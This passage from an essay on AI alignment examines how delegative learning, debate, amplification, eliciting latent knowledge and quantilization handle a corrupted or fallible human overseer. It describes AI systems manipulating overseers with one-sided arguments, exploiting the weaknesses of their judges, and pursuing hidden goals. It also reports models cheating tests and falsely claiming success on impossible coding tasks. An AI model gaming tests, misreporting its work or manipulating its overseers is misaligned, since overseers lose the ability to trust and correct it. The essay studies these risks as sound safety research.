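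This result covers a one-in-a-million advisor only within narrow limits. If we ignore the unknown constant and set τ = 16, the regret bound is about 0.36 for a horizon of ten million steps. For a hundred million steps it is 2, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. The advisor must also be incapable of a fatal mistake again once the danger has passed. Kosoy considers this reasonably realistic, because the agent might rearrange the world so thoroughly that nothing the advisor did afterwards could cause a disaster. But the agent would then have to make a very large and permanent change.

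To cover advisors who are never perfectly safe, Kosoy proposed a limit on how far the agent may depart from the advisor's behaviour. The measure would resemble the infinity-Rényi divergence, which compares a policy π with the advisor's policy *v* by the largest ratio between them:

D(π‖*v*) = ln max π(*a*)/*v*(*a*)

If D is at most ln *k*, the quantilizer's guarantee holds with *k* in place of 1/*q*. An advisor who fails once in a million steps has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in 1,000 steps. If the limit on D applies to all 1,000 steps together, *k* = 10 keeps the agent's chance of failing to at most 1 per cent, but *k* = 1,000 gives no protection because the bound rises to 100 per cent.

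Kosoy described this as future work in 2018 and acknowledged that the existing model, in which a state is either corrupt or sound, was extremely simplified. The agent can measure its distance only from a learned model of the advisor, so the proposal also has to overcome the problem that Cohen and colleagues found with a related penalty. Delegation could solve this problem if the agent asked for help wherever its models of the advisor disagreed by a large factor, but the 2019 algorithm asks only when the advisor would never take an action according to one of those models.

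### Catching a malign hypothesis when it diverges

Shah doubted that traps were the right thing to study. He thought an AI was unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and worried more about an AI causing one deliberately. Kosoy answered that most deliberate catastrophes can also be described as the result of ignorance. If an agent causes a catastrophe by following a malign hypothesis, the hypothesis contains a plan, but the agent as a whole doesn't know that the hypothesis is false.

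In her example, one hypothesis puts the AI on Earth and another puts it in a simulation run by a distant superintelligence called Mu. The two agree until a pivotal moment, when the best action under the Mu hypothesis would be ruinous on Earth. A delegating agent notices that its hypotheses disagree about which actions are safe, and lets the advisor act instead. The advisor behaves as a person on Earth would, so the agent discards the Mu hypothesis.

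The true hypothesis must still be on the agent's list when this happens. If η is one in a thousand and Mu has gained more than 1,000 times the weight of Earth, the agent has discarded Earth and has nothing to ask about. Kosoy accepts that the attack might succeed in such cases. She suggests choosing the prior so that the AI's own source code counts as a single unit of complexity, which could make its location on Earth much simpler to describe. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had already left open how much damage an adversary could do by controlling part of the prior.

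The advisor must act soundly at a moment that the adversary has chosen. If the advisor is unreliable in even a few situations among a million, a malign hypothesis can diverge in one of those. The advisor may then take the ruinous action, which would confirm the wrong hypothesis. The agent may not even ask the advisor, because it is prompted to ask when, under the true hypothesis, the advisor would never do what Mu recommends, and this advisor would do it on rare occasions.

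The advisor also has to understand the long-term consequences of its actions. Jessica Taylor, who devised quantilization, objected that short-term predictions can be tested but long-term ones can't easily be. Kosoy agreed that experiments can't settle some uncertainties, and that the AI must then rely on what it has learned from human judgement. If two hypotheses differ only in what happens ten years later, and the advisor can't foresee it either, the agent can't learn from the advisor's action which hypothesis is true.

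Kosoy claims this protection only against hypotheses that work through the AI's ordinary outputs. She suggests guarding against hypotheses that could exploit the AI's hardware by running the AI under a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, though this would make the AI much slower.

### Plans that the advisor doesn't understand

Shah's most concrete objection is that a harmful plan can look harmless. Suppose an AI whose reward favours paperclips builds a complicated gadget, and the advisor doesn't realise that the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Delegation doesn't seem to help, because the advisor sees no reason to avoid building it.

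Kosoy replied that an advisor wouldn't build a complicated device without understanding it, so the AI may not do so either. To keep this rule from being too restrictive, she imagined that the advisor keeps a diary and acts on a complicated plan only after writing down the reasoning. The AI would have to do the same, so before building a reactor, it would write an explanation that the advisor could have written and would find convincing. This gives some protection against manipulation, because the advisor wouldn't write a strange string of text that hypnotises its reader.

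The diary gives much less protection against one-sided argument, as Kosoy admits. The AI could write down every argument for a plan that the advisor might have thought of and leave out every argument against it. If the advisor normally produced arguments for and against equally often, a page of 20 arguments that all favour the plan would turn up about once in a million pages. It would still pass a check that only tests whether the advisor could have written it. Kosoy hoped to strengthen the diary with ideas from debate, where an opponent would supply the missing arguments, but the scheme would then need a judge who can weigh them.

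Shah also asked whether delegation has any advantage over having a human review all of the AI's actions, apart from saving the human's time. Kosoy said the current version more or less amounts to such a review, with a conservative reviewer. She hopes the version with a divergence limit will produce something better, an AI that does what the advisor would do on their "best day".

Taylor questioned the assumption that there is an advisor who avoids every catastrophe and sometimes acts optimally, since such a person would need to understand a good deal of the AI's model of the world. Kosoy took this partly as a problem of handing over control. A person who acts sanely when left alone may not be able to take over halfway through a plan whose purpose exists only inside the AI. The diary would record that purpose. Taylor replied that an AI that explains its reactor before building it is just a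 transparent AI, which the proposal seemed to need anyway. Kosoy didn't dispute the equivalence, but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the learning rule, given an advisor who keeps a diary.

More broadly, machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that an adversary has designed or that differ from their training data, and Wei Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of this weakness. An AI in charge of a fast-changing world would present its advisor with many unfamiliar situations.

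Kosoy concedes that assuming an advisor who knows about the traps shifts the problem to how people learned about them in the first place. Her tentative explanation is that people have lived in a forgiving environment where a small group could hardly ruin everything. Taylor thinks people avoid large traps by reasoning, and cites nuclear war and ozone-damaging chemicals. Kosoy answers that people acted on those chemicals only after some damage was visible. If she is right about the environment, past survival is weak evidence that people would make good advisors to an AI powerful enough to change that environment.

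The theory also requires the advisor to be ready to take over at any step, which is unrealistic for an AI that acts many times a second, and it assumes that delegating has no effect on the advisor. Kosoy lists both among the assumptions to improve.

### What other theories ask of a mentor

Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda studied an agent that only imitates a demonstrator. It is the pessimistic imitator described earlier, which acts alone only as far as its plausible hypotheses agree. They proved that an event unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, even if the environment never resets.

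Kosoy pointed out that her agent also asks for help when its hypotheses disagree, but the two methods handle a rare mistake by the demonstrator very differently. Suppose the demonstrator pulls the fatal lever once in a million times. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator pulls the lever unaided no more often than that. The demonstrator might also pull it when the imitator asks for help, which at most doubles the risk. The imitator doesn't search for the lever, because it has no reward to maximise.

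The demonstrator can therefore be fallible, but their average behaviour has to be safe enough to copy. However, the imitator doesn't aim to do better than the demonstrator. In Kosoy's example of the 30-digit plan, a faithful imitator would fail along with the advisor.

Benjamin Plaut and colleagues (2025) study when an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking a mentor for help. Their algorithm asks for help with unfamiliar inputs and otherwise follows a standard learning method. They show that if an agent can learn a class of policies in a world without catastrophes, it can also learn them in a world with catastrophes, provided it has a mentor and can transfer knowledge between similar inputs. The agent's regret and its rate of asking for help both go to zero.

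Plaut and colleagues define regret by comparing the agent with the mentor, so the mentor doesn't have to be perfect. But their result requires that the mentor's answer in one situation be nearly as safe in a similar situation as what the mentor would do there. An isolated error breaks this condition. If the agent asks in a rare situation where the mentor is wrong, it will apply the bad answer to all the similar situations, which the mentor would have handled well. Attacks on people tend to create such errors, since a good forgery differs very little from a genuine document. Plaut and colleagues list learning without a mentor as future work.

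### Changes since 2019

One of Kosoy's later schemes, timeline-driven delegative reinforcement learning, still depends on people behaving well in certain ways. For example, a commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* observed that they must give well-calibrated estimates of their chances of success. If the AI had made them overconfident, their estimates would not be well calibrated.

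Kosoy's 2023 status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, still lists traps as an open problem. With traps, finding the best policy is intractable even for a few simple hypotheses, and it isn't clear how to define what an agent can learn or how fast. The report also describes a new protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, meant to learn the user's values reliably and act on them. Marcus Ogren, Kosoy's spouse, wrote in a review that it gives an AI "an unhackable pointer to human values". Ogren's best guess is that some variant could be proved aligned, given assumptions about matters such as human psychology. The protocol is still a hypothesis, and those assumptions would have to cover the possibility of a corrupted user.

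Work on the agenda continues, and *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* links to calls for new researchers from February 2025 and January 2026. Much of the later mathematics concerns hypotheses that leave some probabilities unspecified, so the agent prepares for the worst case they allow. Such hypotheses could eventually help with advisors, because they could leave open what a corrupted person might do. Kosoy's master's thesis proves regret bounds for hypotheses of this kind in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. Choices in bandit problems have no lasting effects, so there are no traps and the learner doesn't need an advisor.

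## Is it defensible to leave the corrupted source out of scope?

Each of the five families leaves at least one kind of corruption to later work. In two short posts in 2018, Wei Dai argued that AI designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe. Several leading researchers agreed with much of the argument but chose to work on something else.

### A small region of good judgement

Wei Dai reasons that people learned their values in a limited range of situations, so their values may fail outside that range, much as an image classifier can fail on unfamiliar pictures. He thinks people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, and badly all around it. Many researchers accept a milder version, in which a person is like a sound program with a few bugs that show up in rare cases.

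Both pictures can fit the same person. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10¹⁸ six-word messages. Suppose people only ever send a trillion of them, or one in a million. Someone might respond sensibly to nearly all of those, but that good record in ordinary life is no evidence about how they would respond to the rest.

An AI could push people out of the region without being hostile. It could give them power faster than their moral development can keep up, or invent entertainments more addictive than any video game. While trying to work out what people most want, it could in effect search for inputs that make their values misfire. If they asked for moral guidance, it could sincerely offer an extremely persuasive but wrong argument. Some of this would happen without AI, but Wei Dai expects AI to speed up new technology more than it speeds up our understanding of how to handle it.

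One of Wei Dai's examples is a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved by accident. May the player shut the game down? Does it matter if the player saves it first but never plans to resume it, or if the same computer is running an identical copy? Gut instincts formed in ordinary life are a poor guide to these questions. Leaving the game on isn't a safe default, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

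Hostile AIs would have a further advantage because they can measure their progress. An AI trying to change someone's values can check whether the person has accepted the new values or started to act in the manipulator's interest. A defending AI has no such test, because it is unclear how to tell manipulation from useful information. Cutting the person off from everyone else would stop the manipulation, but also the conversations through which people improve their values. Christiano and colleagues suggested comparing the paperclip advertisement with rejected messages, which might one day provide a test, but nobody has built it.

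Rohin Shah thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it seems. Classifiers fail on pictures very close to their training images, whereas explicit reasoning has served people well in environments far from the one they evolved in. Reasoning should also help people notice when something is trying to fool them. Another commenter trusted gut feelings more, because they can stop a person whose grand theory calls for mass killing. Wei Dai came to see intuition and reasoning as checks on each other, but both can be wrong in the same direction, and one can override the other. The checks often work against human manipulators, though cults are among the exceptions. Wei Dai doubts that the checks would survive a stronger search. Shah agreed on balance that some arguments are probably both wrong and extremely persuasive.

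Nobody has measured how large the sensible region is, so the strong claim rests on an analogy. But we need only a weaker claim to decide the question of scope, that harmful inputs exist and AI could find them, and the researchers who exclude the problem mostly accept that.

### What does the definition of alignment leave out?

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano defined intent alignment as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". His essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* gives the example of an assistant that buys apples because it believes its user wants them. If the user doesn't, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. An aligned AI can also make moral and psychological mistakes. Christiano accepts that a broader definition is defensible, but thinks it would include many problems that are much less urgent and probably need completely different techniques.

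A good argument for the narrow definition is that an aligned AI would also try to help its users work out what they want, so solving the narrow problem first would help with the broader one. Wei Dai answers that alignment with users is probably far from enough to make people and AI safe together. An AI that lets its users correct it will also let corrupted users correct it, so obedience can reduce safety.

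The definition also excludes less than it seems to, because Christiano distinguishes two human roles in iterated amplification. The overseer trains the system and might be an engineer at Google. The user is whoever the system later helps, such as a visitor to Google's website. An AI that tries to serve a user's corrupted values is still intent-aligned, but an AI trained by a corrupted overseer may never learn to try to help the user. Christiano therefore says that intent alignment requires dealing with the overseer's weaknesses. He would do this partly by training overseers and partly by using them in ways that tolerate the weaknesses that remain.

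The demonstrator, judge, labeller and advisor in the other families are all overseers in this sense, and so are the people whose behaviour a quantilizer's base distribution records. Christiano's definition is a reason to leave corrupted users out of scope, but not corrupted sources.

### Who should work on it, and when?

Christiano calls his disagreement with Wei Dai mild and quantitative. He accepts that some inputs make people behave badly, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he thinks he can do more good working on intent alignment, because he has spent years on one approach to it and built up intuitions that are hard to pass on. He supports other people's work on human corruption. His suggestions include studying which pressures distort values, building AIs that are better at helping people clarify what they want, and setting safer defaults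 in technologies that could manipulate people.

Wei Dai had asked who those other people would be, since a rule that excuses researchers like Christiano might excuse nearly everyone with the right skills. One researcher can reasonably specialise, but a whole field that specialises in the same way leaves a gap. Geoffrey Irving describes a similar effect in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), where he says he thinks comparative advantage, company culture and some groupthink keep safety work at AI companies within a fairly narrow range of strategies. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page lists only seven posts, four of them by Wei Dai. This is a crude sign of the gap, since researchers also discuss the problem under other names.

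Irving plans to spread his future work over several bets because no single one is "all that likely to work". This gives specialists a better defence for leaving the corrupted source out of scope, because one bet can assume an uncorrupted human if others don't. If every bet makes that assumption, a corrupted source can make them all fail.

Shah offered a different reason for waiting. Researchers who hope to improve safety step by step, as AI becomes more capable, can leave this problem to later researchers, who would presumably know more and have better tools. Wei Dai accepted the reasoning but wanted researchers to at least acknowledge that the problem exists and that someone will have to solve it. Shah agreed, and guessed that most researchers would say in private that it was worth thinking about.

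Wei Dai also doubts that there will be enough time. Christiano expects AI systems to do far more of this work than people in the long run, but says a lot of damage could be done before then, for example by AIs that are better at manipulating people than at helping them think.

### Starting with the easy case

A method that fails with a perfect human will usually fail with an imperfect one too, so it makes sense to test the perfect case first. This is partly why the Alignment Research Center put label errors second. Wei Dai objects that researchers may then assume a team of humans is safe, show that adding a slightly stronger AI keeps it safe, and repeat the argument for stronger and stronger AIs. This is a proof by induction, and if the human team was never safe, it doesn't show that any later stage is safe.

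Irving defends imperfect foundations with an analogy from physics. Newton's theory is wrong, but it works over a wide range of speeds and sizes, and physicists knew which of these they had tested long before they had a replacement. Similarly, a debate could end with the verdict that a question lies beyond the range where human judgement has proved reliable. Users would lose access to some of what the AI knows but could still use the rest safely.

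Wei Dai replied that nobody can formally describe the range in which a philosophical theory is right, and that relying on such a theory could be disastrous if there are adversaries around. Irving accepted part of this. His approach needs a world in which people can safely leave some questions unanswered, and it fails if competition between AIs rewards whoever answers them. It restricts the system to answering questions within the scope of the assumption, which is safer than declaring the problem out of scope and then using the system for everything.

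### Is moral error "orthogonal" to debate?

In the comments on the online version of Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch, the researcher Martín Soto distinguishes two kinds of hard question. Some have a true answer that takes a lot of computation to find. Soto expects these to cause trouble in technical subjects before they do in philosophy, and hopes for solutions that work in any subject. Others, such as ethical questions, have no true answer in Soto's view, and people have to decide what they want by weighing their intuitions. Soto sympathises with the worry that humanity could solve intent alignment and then waste most of the future's value by deliberating badly, but says this seems "totally orthogonal" to making debate work in the technical sense.

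That argument is right about the subject matter. A protocol can help people find errors in a machine learning paper without settling any ethical question, and the sketch limits its agent to research questions that don't involve value judgements. The argument is weaker about the judge. Elsewhere in the thread, Wei Dai points out that training may present people with unfamiliar kinds of question. They may answer in confusion, need a long time to think, or meet an unusual input that works on them as a "jailbreak" works on a chatbot. Such an input could appear in a debate about computer code as well as in one about ethics.

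Wei Dai also thinks that the conclusions of human philosophy depend heavily on where it starts, because it is hard to talk people out of a wrong idea once they accept it. Western philosophy split into analytic and continental traditions, and philosophers within each still disagree confidently. If slow, unforced discussion produces such lasting disagreement, a process that optimises arguments to win could have worse results.

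Irving broadly agreed with these concerns. If the questions people need answered are too unlike the ones they can judge, and debaters can't bridge the gap, he expects the protocol won't be competitive with less careful systems. He is more optimistic than Wei Dai that researchers can make progress on the hard philosophy, and that AI will be useful even if they don't.

### Four conditions for an exclusion

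These arguments suggest four conditions under which it is reasonable to leave corruption out:

1. Someone can solve the problem separately and add the solution later.
2. The proposal doesn't increase the pressure on the source.
3. People can notice a failure and correct it.
4. The researchers state the exclusion.

Specialisation depends on being able to separate one problem from another. A bridge designer can leave the quality of steel to the steelmaker because the designer needs only one number, the steel's strength. Similarly, an alignment proposal should depend only on a property of its human source that can be measured and that other researchers can improve. Otherwise, researchers who assumed a perfect human may have to start again for a real one.

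The human source's average error rate is a poor guide to risk when a method gives the AI a high incentive to exploit its overseer, as some do by FAR.AI's ratings. Similarly, the average strength of steel would tell a bridge designer little if builders always put the weakest beam where the load was greatest. Leaving the corrupted source out of scope is much harder to defend for these methods than for pure imitation, because they help to cause the corruption.

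Shah's plan to solve the problem later depends on correction, which is difficult when the human source is the standard of correctness, since a person who has been talked into new values doesn't want the old ones back. Correction must also be fast enough, and FAR.AI warns that an AI may find ways to exploit its overseer's model faster than people can provide corrective feedback, or may learn to trick the people too.

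Stating the exclusion takes one sentence, and it lets users see where the results hold and other researchers see what is left to do. But the statement is only a warning, and can't make up for failing to meet the other conditions.

Low pressure and good correction can partly replace each other. Let *N* be the number of decisions, ε the source's ordinary failure rate, *k* the factor by which the proposal raises that rate, and *r* the share of failures that people catch and undo. The expected number of lasting failures is then

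*N* × ε × *k* × (1 − *r*)

With our one-in-a-million source, 1,000 decisions and no extra pressure, this is at most 0.001. If the proposal makes failures 1,000 times likelier, the bound rises to 1, and catching 99 per cent of them lowers it to 0.01. But *r* is likely to fall as *k* rises. Inputs selected to fool a judge will often fool reviewers with the same weaknesses, so people would catch the smallest share of failures where the search for such inputs has been strongest.

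### How the five families fare

| Family | Separable? | Extra pressure on the source | Correctable? | Stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Partly | Low if the model only imitates | Partly | In essays, not in the 2018 paper |
| Debate | Partly | High | Only where single errors do little harm | Yes |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Mostly | Depends on how developers use the reporter | Not if the reporter hides the failure | Yes |
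| Quantilization | Yes | At most a factor of 1/*q* | Depends on the action | As a premise about the base |
| Learning-theoretic | No | Low at first | No, if the advisor enters a trap | Yes |

The human in *amplification* is hard to separate from the rest of the proposal because security amplification would change what every copy sees and how it works. The pressure to exploit weaknesses is lower than in debate. FAR.AI notes that the model has an incentive to avoid asking its copies questions that would make them fail. But the model knows its own weaknesses well, so FAR.AI rates its ability to exploit itself as high and the overall risk as medium. Developers could correct a bad round of training if they noticed it before the error carried into the next round.

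*Debate* has the clearest problem with pressure. Irving's error rate ε gives other researchers a number to work on, but training changes which questions reach the judge, so nobody can measure the relevant rate once and rely on it. A commenter on the safety case sketch expected two superhuman debaters to end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead of explaining difficult truths. A member of Buhl and colleagues' team admitted being unsure, but mainly hoped that recursive debate favours honesty, because one inconsistency can lose the game and a debater can't bury it among many claims. The team member also called the argument that a few errors would do little harm the weakest part of the sketch, since an agent might persuade people to abandon the precautions. Debate can't reasonably leave the corrupted judge out of scope, and Irving's work on human error is an attempt to bring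 part of the problem back in.

For *eliciting latent knowledge*, postponing the problem of corrupted labels is reasonable until there is a method whose tolerance for errors can be measured. The pressure on a finished reporter would depend on how it was used. FAR.AI says that a tool used only to inspect a model gives the model no direct training incentive to fool it. Developers still create some indirect pressure if they use the results to decide when to stop training or which settings to change, much as researchers come to overfit a test they use repeatedly. If developers trained the vault's planner to satisfy the reporter, the pressure would be direct. A reporter that copied people's mistakes would then push the planner to exploit what people overlook and would report that all was well, so nobody would know that anything needed correcting.

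*Quantilization* comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Its guarantee relies only on the expected harm of the base distribution, which other people can try to reduce, and developers choose how much extra pressure to apply when they set *q*. The method also selects among actions people might take, and doesn't try to change the people themselves. It is weakest on correction, because the theorem allows a rare action that nobody can undo. Learning the base distribution from data also weakens the separation, since the imitator can add dangers the humans never posed.

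In the *learning-theoretic* family, Kosoy replied to Wei Dai that severe failures of judgement in situations people can't comprehend are a special case of her corrupt states. She has tried to include much of what Wei Dai describes, and agrees that a lot more work remains. Her 2019 theorem still excludes an advisor who fails without the agent's help, and this case is hard to add later because the proof only works if the chance of such a failure is exactly zero. The agent does not try to fool its advisor, but if it changes the world a great deal, the advisor will face more and more unfamiliar situations, and any mistake that leads into a trap is by definition permanent.

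### Could AI researchers solve it later?

Shah's argument is more attractive if the later researchers are AIs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines a plan in which people and copies of one AI agent work on aligning the next, slightly stronger agent. They produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If that probability is high enough, the new agent joins the research on its successor, and people gradually hand over more of the work.

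Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the agents don't sabotage the research. Much of the work consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how far a test of honesty in the laboratory predicts honesty elsewhere. Training for approval favours mistakes that reviewers miss. The agents may also make errors so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them, or give arguments that people cannot follow.

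They cite signs of this in models available in early 2026. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. Many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but Bowkis and colleagues expect harder tasks to produce errors that are harder to find.

Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose the chance that the agent is unsafe starts at 50 per cent, and each paper halves the odds. If we treat the papers as independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless, the chance that the agent is unsafe is about 5 per cent,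 50 times higher.

Their argument applies especially to research on corrupted humans. Suppose the agents develop a theory of which arguments manipulate people, but it overlooks a weakness that all the reviewers share. The reviewers are unlikely to notice the gap, and may even prefer this theory to a better one that challenges something they are sure of. Training on their approval would then reward the agents for leaving the weakness out. In other sciences, later experiments often expose such mistakes, but in alignment the first clear sign of an error might come from a misaligned AI that people have already released.

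Better oversight might help, but Bowkis and colleagues observe that existing methods, including debate and amplification, assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Splitting up a task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider how often that is true in alignment research an open question.

This doesn't make the plan circular in every case. People discovered optical illusions with the same eyes that the illusions fool, because they could check the lines with a ruler. Experiments with known answers can provide a similar check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts problems that only experts can judge, having agents continue research projects whose results they haven't seen, and hiding errors in a collection of papers to see which ones reviewers miss. AI researchers could run many such tests and learn a good deal about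 when people accept false claims. The method works less well for manipulated values, because the experts may have changed their minds for the same bad reasons as everyone else.
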